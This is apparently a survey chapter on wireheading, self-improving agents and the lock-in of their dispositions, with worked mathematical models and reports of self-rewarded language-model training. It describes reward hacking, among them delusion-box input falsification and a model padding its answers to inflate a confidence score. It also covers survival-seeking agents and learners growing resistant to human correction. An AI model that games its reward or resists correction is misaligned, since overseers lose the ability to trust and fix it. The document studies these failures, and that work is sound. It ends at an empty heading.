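All these rewards depend on what the agent observes, which makes wireheading possible. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to replace any input with another. A robot that sticks a photograph of a tidy room over its camera has made a crude delusion box. The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function, but an agent with a delusion box can leave the function alone and falsify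 the function's inputs. The paper considers four types of agent.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Fakes those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
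| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible worlds | Does not use it consistently |

The reward-seeker will use the box even if it is uncertain that the box exists, provided the probability is high enough. Let *P* be that probability, and let *r* be the average reward the agent would earn without using the box if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step, because a working box gives a reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), which assumes the agent would earn a perfect reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds.

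The goal-seeker may need much less evidence, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If honest success takes ten steps and the box could fake it in three, a probability above 1 in 128 is enough.

A knowledge-seeker gains nothing from the delusion box because it already knows what it has programmed the box to show. While the box is on, it also blocks observations that would reveal more about the outside world. The agent might try the box to find out how it works, but then has a reason to turn it off. Ring and Orseau presented this as an argument rather than a full proof. Their knowledge-seeker also sought entropy, so it could resist the delusion box but still get stuck watching random noise on a television. The later information-seeking design avoids that weakness.

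Empowerment does not provide this protection. A robot that can use the box to write any black-and-white picture to its own 200-pixel camera has 200 bits of influence over its next input, compared with 2 bits from moving around a room. By the formula above, it should value access to the box very highly, even if it never chooses a particular picture.

Ring and Orseau then let the world alter the agent's code. Under simplified conditions, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one that wants only to survive, because it can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact. An agent focused on survival may also stop exploring. If it comes to believe an action could erase its code, it never tries that action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed. The prediction-seeker must replace its real inputs to predict them perfectly, but it may need those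 inputs to notice a threat. A knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, but it must learn as well as survive.

### Utility over a model of the world

Hibbard proposed a remedy that could work for many goals, because most designers want a machine that does something other than gather knowledge. The agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the world in that model. Hibbard compared this to his concern for his dogs. When they were out of sight, he judged their happiness by where he believed they were and what he believed they were doing. A false picture of contented dogs would not satisfy him if he knew it was false.

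In one of his examples, the agent can observe a switch that takes a random position every four steps and otherwise stays put. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it falsifies its view of the switch, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. The agent's model predicts this loss, so the agent does not falsify its view.

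The remedy has several limits:

- The designer has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. "John Smith is healthy" is useful only if the agent's model comes to contain something that matches John Smith and his health.
- Hibbard demonstrated the idea with two small examples and did not prove it for a broad class of agents.
- In a world without randomness, an agent with a perfect model can predict everything, so it no longer has any reason to keep observing.
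- The model must be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

Hibbard's agent needs to start with a training utility function, which makes it explore until its model is good enough. It then switches to its permanent goal. Hibbard expected that real agents would have to keep some of this early motive to explore, because they would never finish learning about the world.

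### Agents that set their own tasks

Recent work has turned to agents that choose their own tasks as well as their actions. Nachkov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built a language-model agent that writes its own tasks in ordinary language and then attempts them. Its designers made task-writing a fixed stage of the program, so the agent did not start doing it spontaneously. Similarly, *Is this machine playing?* (2026) argues that in earlier agents that select their own goals or environments, an engineered signal, such as novelty or learning progress, still defines what counts as improvement.

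*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that most current language-model agents aren't curious in the sense defined by Schmidhuber, a co-author. Such an agent can try many ideas and read the results, but its weights stay the same and nothing directs it to the experiment from which it would learn most. In the paper's example of investigating a new material, a merely varied agent generates hypotheses and tests them in any order, while a curious agent predicts the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, runs the experiment that would best separate them, and keeps what it learns for later use.

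Amayuelas and colleagues found no system that fully meets all their conditions, including choosing what to investigate. A few systems come close. AutoDiscovery prompts a language model to rate its belief in a hypothesis before and after a test on real data, and uses the change as a reward to guide its search. It chooses its own questions, but only about datasets that people supply. WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about its surroundings and acts without external reward. In its experiments, prediction error worked better as an internal reward than learning progress, which was hard to estimate.

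*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a bonus for exploring from a real interest in the task. It warns that an agent with such an interest might prefer tasks that are useless to people or beyond their control.

### Would these motives produce a better machine?

Boyden required each machine to want to do its work and to build a lasting motivation into the next. Rewarding a machine for surprise gives it the opposite incentive, because a better model makes fewer errors and so earns less reward. In the series above, an agent that keeps learning about the device can collect a total surprise of 500. If it could freeze its model at the start, it would collect 100 at every step for as long as it ran.

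An agent rewarded for learning progress has a reason to become a better learner, at least for a while. Suppose an upgrade would let the agent remove 50% of its remaining error at each step instead of 20%. With a starting error of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, studying the device is worth 91 with the upgrade and 71 without it. Once the error has fallen to 1, the same upgrade adds only about 0.2. The incentive could return if a more capable machine found patterns in what had looked like noise to the old one, but the old machine would have to expect this before seeing any of them.

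A machine that can edit itself might erase what it has learned so that it can earn the reward for learning it again. Bhaskara and Wang point out that this is possible because one-step rewards ignore errors on earlier observations. A score that covers the whole history, and subtracts for anything the agent forgets, would remove the gain.

None of these formulas automatically rewards a machine for what a separate successor learns. The reward may depend on whose model improves, just as Salib's machine values the metal it bends itself. Empowerment has a similar limit, because a new arm, sensor or obedient successor increases the machine's influence, but an independent successor may reduce it.

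An information-seeking agent comes closest to Boyden's requirement if its utility function counts knowledge that its successors gain. It would then have a reason to build a more capable successor and give it the same goal. The motive would last only while there was more to learn, and the agent would have no reason of its own to use its discoveries for anything other than learning more.

*Emotion-Gradient Metacognitive RSI (Part I)* (Ando, 2025) proposes a way to connect intrinsic reward directly to self-improvement, but it is theoretical and presents no experiments. The design calculates a reward from the agent's confidence, expected error and novelty, and uses that reward to drive changes to the agent's own code. The agent generates possible goals and scores each by how much it expects to gain on that goal by rewriting itself. To prevent stagnation early on, the agent also has a 5% chance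 of receiving a small bonus at each step.

Ando doesn't show that such a motive would last, but assumes that the agent has at least some fixed chance of generating a new goal at every step. The reward also leaves room for wireheading. With Ando's suggested starting values, the reward is about 1.27. If the agent's confidence rises from 0.5 to its maximum of 1 while its expected error stays at the worst possible level, the reward rises to about 3.45. Ando intends the agent's confidence to match its actual accuracy, but if a rewrite broke that calibration, the agent could get more reward by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

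## How early choices can lock in: mathematical models

Many of the failures described so far build up over several redesigns, because each version starts from whatever the last one left behind. The simplest mathematical model of such a process is an *iterated map*:

x(t+1) = f(x(t))

The variable x(t) measures some disposition of version *t*, and the function f gives the value of x after one redesign. If a coding agent tests its work on 70% of its jobs, for example, x is 0.7. A fixed point is a value *p* for which f(p) = p, so a redesign leaves it unchanged.

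A fixed point is *stable* if the process returns to it after a small disturbance. Each redesign multiplies a small distance from *p* by roughly the slope of *f* at *p*. With a slope of 0.5, a distance of 0.04 shrinks to 0.02 and then 0.01. With a slope of 1.5, it grows to 0.06 and then 0.09. The fixed point is therefore stable if the absolute value of the slope is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. Boyden wrote in MIT Technology Review that points near a fixed point will often move towards it, but they move away if the fixed point is unstable.

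### A worked example

The following function is an illustration and does not come from measurements of any real system:

f(x) = x + 2x(1−x)(x−0.5)

The function f(x) multiplies out to 3x² − 2x³, the chance that at least two of three independent runs turn out a certain way when each has a chance x of doing so. It therefore describes a simple training method. For each job, a developer runs the coding agent three times and trains the next version to do what most of the runs did, either testing the work or skipping the test. If the current agent tests its work at rate x and its successor learns the majority choice perfectly, the successor's testing rate is f(x).

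The fixed points are 0 ("never test"), 0.5 and 1 ("always test"). The slope is 6x(1−x), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, so those points are stable. At x = 0.5 the slope is 1.5, so that point is unstable.

| Redesigns | Testing rate, starting at 0.55 | Testing rate, starting at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The two agents begin 10 percentage points apart and end up with opposite habits. The first redesign moves each by only 2.5 points, so an inspector at that stage would see little cause for alarm. A smaller initial lead delays the result without changing it. An agent that starts at 0.501 takes 17 redesigns to pass 0.98, and making the initial lead ten times smaller adds about six more.

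Most starting points are much less sensitive to small changes. Agents that start at 0.7 and 0.9 both end up testing everything, so the difference between them disappears. In this model, small early differences have lasting effects only near the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

The contraction theorem that Goertzel used would rule out such a boundary, but it does not apply to this map because the map's slope is above 1 between about 0.21 and 0.79.

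A model with a fixed f also leaves out changes to the procedure that produces or approves later changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats these as a separate kind of self-improvement. They alter f itself and may move the boundary while the process is running.

Researchers use similar models to study how ability grows. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI that makes research more productive as it becomes more capable, while each advance makes the next one harder to achieve. The balance between these two effects helps determine whether improvement becomes self-sustaining. The model has no variable for goals, so a machine could meet the model's conditions for rapid growth while the machine's habit of testing was falling to zero.

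### What outside correction changes

People can also intervene between redesigns. Suppose that after each one they move the agent's testing rate a fraction *c* of the remaining way to 1. The process becomes

x(t+1) = (1−c) f(x(t)) + c

With *c* at 5%, the boundary drops from 0.5 to 0.44, and the bad resting state rises from 0 to 0.06. An agent that starts at 0.45 is therefore above the boundary, and it reaches 0.99 after 13 redesigns. But if people skip only the correction after the first redesign, the agent falls to 0.425, below the new boundary. It then settles at 0.06, even if they apply the 5% correction after every later redesign.

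Stronger correction removes the trap. Any fixed point other than x = 1 must satisfy (1−x)(1+2x) = 1/(1−c). The left side never exceeds 9/8, so no other fixed point exists once *c* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. With *c* at 12%, even an agent that has fallen to x = 0.02 recovers, although it needs about 30 redesigns.

A single large correction can also work if it carries the agent past 0.5. An agent that starts at 0.45 needs a correction of just over 0.05 before any redesigns, but 0.48 after seven uncorrected ones.

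This calculation assumes that the people making the corrections agree and don't change their minds. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models repeated retraining on outputs that different parties select in turn. It finds that the result depends on the order and power of the selectors, and favours limits set by the model's owner over refinements by the public. Like the calculation, it assumes that people's preferences stay fixed. If the models influence those preferences, the target of the correction changes, and people may stop pushing the agent towards the value they would originally have chosen.

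### Drift, reinforcement and irreversible steps

When a machine's dispositions change over many versions, the cause may be random drift, a self-reinforcing process or an irreversible step. These can look alike in the history of a single machine, but they respond differently to correction.

In random drift, nothing pulls the disposition x back or pushes it further in the direction it has already taken. If each redesign moves x up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical distance from the start is 0.10 after 100 redesigns and 0.50 after 2,500. Early steps count no more than late ones. If people remove 10% of the accumulated error at each redesign, the typical distance levels off at about 0.02, even if they start late.

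The standard model of self-reinforcement is the Pólya urn. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes the original version, in which an urn begins with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The share of red balls always settles at some value, and at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

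Early draws have the most influence. If the first ball drawn is red, the share of red rises from one-half to two-thirds, and the chance that red ends up in the majority rises from 50% to 75%. Drawing red from an urn with 50 balls of each colour raises the share by only half a percentage point. An early imbalance also becomes harder to reverse as the urn fills. If 3 of 10 balls are red, it takes 4 more red balls to reach an even split, but if 300 of 1,000 are red, it takes 400.

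Pólya's urn reinforces each colour in proportion to its share, so it has no preferred resting state. Economists call it *increasing returns* when the leader's advantage grows as its share grows. For example, a programming language with more users attracts more people to write tools for it, and the tools attract more users. An urn can represent this if the chance of adding a red ball is a function G of the current share of red. According to a theorem in *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026), if G is smooth, the share settles at a fixed point of G where the slope is at most 1.

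The coding agent's f can serve as G if each step consists of drawing three balls with replacement and adding a ball of the majority colour. The urn must then end up almost entirely red or almost entirely black, because the slope at 0.5 is too steep for it to settle at an even split. *On some generalized reinforced random walks on integers* (2008) adds that the urn has some chance of ending at each stable fixed point. Even an urn that starts with nine red balls and one black ball may end up almost entirely black, whereas the iterated map always goes to 1 from a start above 0.5.

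The map and the urn correspond to different ways of training a successor. In the map, each version learns only from the one before it. In the urn, each version adds to the accumulated data, and the next one learns from all of it. Keeping old data makes bad habits develop more slowly, but it also makes established habits harder to change.

An irreversible step removes the means of going back, and it need not be part of any trend. If a company sends its routers an update that breaks remote updating, it can't fix them remotely, however well they worked before. If each redesign of a machine has a 1% chance of destroying the channel through which people correct it, the chance that the channel is gone passes one-half at the 69th redesign and approaches certainty as redesigns continue. The channel has a good chance of lasting indefinitely only if the risk per redesign falls fast enough. If that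 risk starts at 1% and halves with each redesign, the total risk stays below 2%.

An agent that freezes its own learning, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent may do, takes a step of this kind on purpose. The bad habit in the coding example is different because a developer with full access can still retrain the agent, although corrections that are too small will not remove the habit.

### The utility-learning tension

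A learner that keeps raising the degree of its polynomial can damage its ability to learn, even though each edit looks like an improvement. Wang and colleagues, who give this example, use the term *utility-learning tension* for the conflict between better performance on current evidence and a guarantee of learning from limited data.

The *VC dimension* of a set of models measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way. For classifiers based on a polynomial in one variable, it is the polynomial's degree plus one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap between a model's error on its training data and its true error is at most about √(*K*/*m*), where *K* is the VC dimension and *m* is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and a VC dimension of 10, the gap is at most about 0.1. If the VC dimension is 1,000 instead, the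 limit is about 1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

The required fixed limit must apply to the VC dimension of all the reachable models taken together, because limiting each step separately isn't enough. A machine could replace its model with a fixed table that gives one answer to each question. The table has no flexibility, so its VC dimension is zero. But a machine that can choose any table can match any set of data, including random noise.

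The safeguard, a test margin combined with a cap on flexibility, also limits the number of edits the machine can make, because each accepted edit must, with high probability, reduce the true error by at least the margin. If the error starts at 40%, the lowest error possible under the cap is 30%, and the margin is 2 percentage points, the machine can make at most five edits. It then reaches a fixed point and can go further only if new data justify a higher cap. The safeguard fails if the machine can edit the rule that enforces it.

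An early version of the paper included two small experiments on artificial data. In one, an agent classified points using a polynomial whose degree it could raise to 30. It had 150 training examples, 35% of them deliberately mislabeled. When the agent accepted any increase that did not worsen its fit to the training data, its final error rate on new data was 40.9%. With the safeguard, the rate was 35.0%, close to the best possible with so many wrong labels.

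The experiment supports testing edits on separate data more clearly than it supports the cap. The cap was 31, the VC dimension of a polynomial of degree 30 in one variable, so it never blocked anything if the agent measured flexibility that way. The early version's general proof that machines will exceed every limit also assumed that a machine's utility includes a bonus for flexibility itself. A machine whose utility depends only on accurate predictions has no such bonus, though it may still overrate a close fit to a small sample.

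In the other experiment, the set of models stayed the same and the agent could only keep training. An agent that stopped at a fixed training budget had a smaller gap between its training and test results than one that continued for 50,000 steps.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* also compares how the two learners respond to correction. Training beyond the budget left accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.5% instead of 91.7%. Wang, Dorchen and Jin then gave each learner the same small set of corrections and measured how much it improved on similar cases. The learner that had stopped improved by 0.50 percentage points, and the one that had continued improved by 0.44. Each figure is uncertain by more than 0.3 points, so this is slight evidence that the extra training made the learner harder to correct.

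Their theoretical concern deserves more weight than the measurement. They describe a learner whose edits gradually make it less responsive to human corrections, but not to task rewards. In the coding example, a correction strength of 12% rescues an agent from any starting point. If an edit makes the agent a tenth less responsive to corrections, the strength falls to 10.8%, just below the critical value of one-ninth (about 11.1%). The trap then returns, and an agent that starts near zero stalls at about 0.21. An agent already at 1 would behave as before, so ordinary tests would not detect the loss of responsiveness.

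### Addiction and the hope of a broad basin

Yudkowsky and Soares compare some self-modification to drug addiction in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe addiction as, in a sense, a self-reinforcing spiral of self-modifications. Some people start by mistake or by choice, and are then never willing or able to turn back.

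Lock-in can mean being unwilling to change or being unable to. An unwilling addict could stop but no longer thinks it worthwhile, because the addiction has altered the judgement that would have led them to stop. An addict who is unable to stop may still want to. Many people recover from addiction, often with outside help, which suggests that it is more like a deep basin of attraction than a point of no return. The basin might be deeper for a machine that can rewrite its own values, since it could also remove any regret that would have led it to seek help.

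A machine that corrects its own flaws will arguably judge them by its present idea of a flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined may just become more dangerous. They also imagine an AI that begins with something like human curiosity, decides on reflection that calculating the value of information would be more efficient, and deletes the curiosity. Unlike an addict, this machine leaves a good state without any outside disturbance, so the good state was never a fixed point.

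Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, has argued that a good enough start could have the opposite effect. He reasons that an ordinary agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will pass the distortion on to its successors, and that the distortion may grow if later agents also copy imperfectly. A *corrigible* agent, one that helps people correct it, instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even where its own differ.

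Let x be the size of the distortion in an agent's goals, and f(x) its size after one redesign. An agent that preserves its goals perfectly has f(x) = x, so every distortion is a fixed point, and small copying errors produce random drift. If a corrigible agent finds and removes half of the remaining distortion at each redesign, f(x) = x/2, and an initial distortion of 0.4 falls below 0.01 after six redesigns. Christiano's argument therefore requires only that the first machine have a strong enough tendency to correct its values, not that those values be exactly right.

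The agent's tendency to correct its errors must also survive the redesigns. If the agent is wrong about how tidy its overseer likes a room, asking will correct the error. But if it is wrong about what counts as the overseer's preference, for instance by treating any click on an approval button as approval, asking may only confirm the mistake. The basin of attraction can therefore be broad for errors of detail but narrow for errors in the method of correction, which a model with a single number x can't represent.

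*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstraction of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, understand its problems and devise fixes. Corrigibility matters because an agent without it would have a reason to interfere with this process. On this account, much of the pull towards better values is outside correction by the engineers, and it is only as strong as their ability to find and understand the faults.

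Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that a broad basin is possible and still expect machines to start outside it, because they think AIs will by default lack the motives that sometimes lead people to become kinder. Christiano's hope depends on training a disposition to accept correction, which may be easier than training human values in full. Neither argument shows how wide the basin is for any actual training method.

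### What data would determine the shape of f

One long run reveals little about f, because it follows a single path and may never come near a boundary. A better experiment would prepare several versions of a machine with different values of x, put each through the same redesign, and measure x again. If versions at 0.45 and 0.55 moved to 0.425 and 0.575, the gap between them would have grown from 0.10 to 0.15, which implies a slope of about 1.5 and an unstable point nearby. A model that rewards itself and approaches its resting state geometrically would show a slope below 1 near that state.

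Such an experiment needs many tests. With 1,000 jobs per measurement, the sampling error in the change in the gap is about 0.03, too large to establish that the gap grew by 0.05. With 10,000 jobs, the error falls to 0.01. Researchers would also have to repeat each redesign with different random seeds to separate the effect of the starting point from chance. Measurements of drift between generations provide some points on the curve, but usually from only one starting value.

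Two further measurements would show whether a bad state could be reversed. One is to give successive versions the same set of corrections, as *Agentic Safety* recommends, and record how much each version's behaviour changes. If the change shrank steadily from version to version, that would be a warning even if every version behaved well. The other is to measure how much retraining it takes to restore the original behaviour in later versions that have acquired a bad habit. If the amount rises with each generation but stays finite, the process is reinforcing itself. If no amount of retraining works on versions after a certain redesign, that redesign may contain an irreversible step.

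## Experiments in which language models reward themselves

In one kind of self-training, a language model's only reward is a score computed from its own output. Researchers have derived how each update changes the model and compared the result with real training runs.

Developers usually use an answer key to train models to reason. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Because answer keys are expensive and get harder to write as models approach expert ability, several teams have instead rewarded the model for matching its own most common answer or for being confident.

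The developers' program still samples the answers, computes the score and adjusts the weights, and the model doesn't control whether training continues. These experiments can therefore show whether a self-generated score keeps making a model more accurate, but not whether a model would choose to go on improving.

### Agreement as a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on test questions without using the answers. (The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning.) For each question, the model wrote 64 solutions, and a program took the most frequent final answer as the label. If solution *i* ends in the answer a_i, and a* is the most frequent answer, the reward is

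r_i = 1 if a_i = a*, and 0 otherwise.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition. On MATH-500, a broader set of mathematics problems, its score rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The model gained more than it would have by learning to give its old majority answer every time. On one set of competition problems, the original model's majority answer over 1,024 attempts was right 50.8% of the time, while the trained model was right on 68.1% of single attempts. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the labels improve along with the model, because each round of voting uses the model's latest version.

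They also explain how training can work when many labels are wrong. On AIME 2024, the most common answer, which served as the label, was at first correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and ten attempts produce two 3s, one 7 and seven other wrong answers, all different. The label is then 3, so the two 3s are wrongly rewarded and the 7 wrongly gets 0. The other seven answers correctly get 0, so seven of the ten rewards are right.

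In this example, however, only the two 3s earn a reward, so training on this question alone would make the model more likely to answer 3. To improve accuracy, the method needs questions on which the model's most common answer is already correct, or general habits that carry over from one question to another. In a test with a smaller model, Zuo and colleagues found a gain of 45 percentage points on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 17 on the hardest.

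### Confidence as a reward

INTUITOR, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, doesn't compare final answers at all. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. INTUITOR rewards answers for which these predictions are far from uniform:

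self-certainty = −(1/(n × V)) × Σ_i Σ_j log(V × p_ij)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, *V* is the vocabulary size, and p_ij is the probability the model gave to token *j* at position *i*. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a prediction of 25% for each scores 0. A prediction of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% scores 0.43, and one of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% scores 2.08. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

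Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model wrote seven answers to each problem, and the training program scored each answer by the model's confidence in it. The program then subtracted the group's average score from each score, divided by the standard deviation, and made the more confident answers more likely. The researchers compared the results with those from other training signals.

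| Training signal | MATH-500 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | CRUXEval-O (reasoning about code) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 23.6% | 9.3% |
| Answer key | 63.6% | 82.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% |
| Own majority answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 29.9% | 8.6% |
| Own confidence (INTUITOR) | 61.2% | 79.2% | 41.6% | 15.3% |

Models trained with INTUITOR scored almost as well in mathematics as models trained with an answer key, and better on code, which was not in the training data. The coding result depended on a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the coding score was 8.1%, lower than before training.

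Some of the improvement probably comes from using existing abilities better. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B at first scored 0.2% on GSM8K because it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, and INTUITOR raised its score to 71.1%. The model is unlikely to have learned school mathematics from its own confidence. When Zhao and colleagues tried the method on a Llama base model whose accuracy was near zero, the accuracy stayed there.

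They also found a clear case of wireheading in a run where a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to add an extra, already solved problem to the end of each answer. This raised its confidence score while its accuracy collapsed. The trick did not appear when the current model did the scoring. But larger models collapsed at the start of training even when the current model scored the answers, until the team simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more answers.

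The successful runs were too short to show whether the gains would last. At 128 problems per update, one pass through the 7,500 problems takes about 59 updates.

### Why the first favourite wins

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what happens if training of this kind continues. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the standard method, which uses an answer key.) Their main theorem concerns majority voting.

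Each update is meant to increase the expected reward without moving the policy too far. Suppose the training program maximises the expected reward minus β times the distance from the current policy, where β now means the weight of that penalty. A standard result is that the best new policy is the current one with the probability of each answer multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

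Let *p* be the current probability of the majority answer. Its reward is 1, so its probability becomes p × e^(1/β) before rescaling. Every other answer has a reward of 0 and is multiplied by e^0 = 1, so together they stay at 1 − p. Dividing by the total gives

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). The table shows the result for β = 1 when the majority answer starts at 40% and a rival at 30%.

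| Full steps | Majority answer | Rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |
| 4 | 97% | 1% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.5% |

The numbers are the same whether or not the majority answer is right. If the majority answer is right, accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 99%. If the rival answer is right, accuracy falls from 30% to 0.5%, but the model becomes just as confident. He and colleagues call this process *sharpening* because it concentrates probability on the answer the model already preferred.

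According to the theorem, the majority answer's probability approaches 1 geometrically if the same answer wins every vote and each update increases its probability by at least a fixed fraction of a full step. Real training makes small updates that each cover only part of a full step. If each update covered a tenth of a full step, the majority answer would need about 70 updates to get from 40% to 99%.

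He and colleagues checked both assumptions on four problems, using 1,024 attempts per vote. On one problem, the majority answer's share rose from 13% at the first step to 39% at the tenth, 91% at the twentieth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. The majority answer stayed the same throughout on all four problems. But with only eight attempts per vote, an answer with a 30% share will sometimes beat one with 40%, and a few such results early on could change which answer takes over.

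Certainty is a stable fixed point of this update because the update's slope there is e^(−1/β), or 0.37 when β = 1. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) derives a closely related result for a model with two possible answers and three samples per vote. If *p* is the probability of one answer, the average push on its log-odds is p(1−p)(2p−1). The same expression gives the change per redesign for the example coding agent that drifts towards always or never testing its work.

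The proof does not cover every self-generated reward. He and colleagues sketch a similar argument for most of those it leaves out, and they say that self-certainty, the reward INTUITOR uses, needs a separate analysis.

### The rise and the fall

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote in one run and the true answer in the other. At first the two runs improved about equally on three competition benchmarks, and the majority-vote run was sometimes ahead. Later the majority-vote run's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

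The team tested whether better settings would prevent this collapse. They tried five self-generated rewards while varying the randomness of the answers, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the original model, and the number of attempts per problem. Nearly every setting eventually failed. Under majority voting, the penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 updates. More attempts per problem made the vote more reliable but also made the collapse come sooner, within 180 updates with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16. With 8 or fewer, the model did not collapse during the first pass through the data. Even with all the most stable settings combined, it collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes.

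The rewards failed in three ways:

- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty lost accuracy slowly. Self-certainty was the most stable of the five rewards in several tests, but it also brought little improvement.
- **Ever shorter answers.** One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 20-token answer 0.12, so the model learned to write too little.
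- **Repetition.** Two rewards averaged the model's certainty over all the tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the model could raise its average by padding the answer with it.

Shortening and padding are forms of wireheading, but the gradual decline under majority voting can happen without wireheading. The model only has to become more likely to give the answers it already gave most often.

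He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems for 100 rounds, using one of the certainty rewards. Training changed the model's top answer from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had started with. This is path-dependence in an actual language model, though a developer with an answer key could presumably retrain it.

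How soon a model collapses depends on its prior knowledge. Under settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models took between 14 and 195 updates before fewer than 1% of their rewards were accurate. Models that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from ordinary training with an answer key. He et al. suggest using the time to collapse to test which models are worth training, since the test needs no answer key and takes less than a fifth of the computation of ordinary training.

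The learning signal also runs out. Under the usual training method, the program compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If all eight attempts agree, each earns a reward of 1, which equals the average, so the program has no difference to learn from. A machine motivated only by agreement would then have no reason to change, even if all its answers were wrong. Boyden called this kind of dead end a fixed point. The curiosity rewards also shrink as the learner succeeds, but only because it has learned something about the world.

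### Why more problems make things worse

Training on small datasets avoids the collapse. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 updates on sets of different sizes. With 32 or 128 problems, its answers to the training problems became almost unanimous, but it kept its general ability. With 512 or more, it collapsed. Training on the 40 problems of a single competition also avoided collapse and improved results on a different competition.

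Training on small sets did not cause a general loss of ability, even when the labels were bad. In one test, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 updates, none of the majority answers were correct, but the model's scores on two competitions had still improved. A model can therefore sharpen on its training problems without becoming less able in general. He and colleagues think that a small set changes the model only locally. In their measurements, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32.

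Ding proposed a more exact explanation. All the problems share the model's weights, so a bias that affects every answer, such as a preference for short answers or for a particular number, receives a training signal from every problem at once. With *N* problems, the part of the model specific to one problem receives only 1/*N* of the signal. In a larger set, each answer therefore takes longer to settle, and a shared bias has more time to grow before it does. Ding's formula for the number of problems at which collapse begins is

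N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

where δ is the size of the chance imbalance that starts the bias, λ is how strongly the problems are linked, and *G* is larger for models that start out less certain. Doubling λ cuts the safe number of problems to roughly a quarter.

In one set of simulations, where the model began with the right majority answer on 80% of problems, the threshold was about 536. Below it, accuracy stayed near 80%, but above it the model came to give the same answer to every problem, so the reward approached 1 while accuracy fell to 50%. Close to the threshold, runs with identical settings ended differently. Random sampling determined the outcome in roughly the first third of training, and later training did not change it. These simulations are the clearest demonstration so far that chance events early in self-rewarded training can have permanent effects, but they describe a toy model.

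Ding also trained a small neural network to judge which half of a six-digit sequence has the larger sum. Ding built one version so that no change could push all its answers in the same direction, and it never collapsed. When Ding restored a shared bias, the collapse returned. The theory's best forecasts of individual outcomes from the untrained network were right no more often than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

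### Repairs and outside checks

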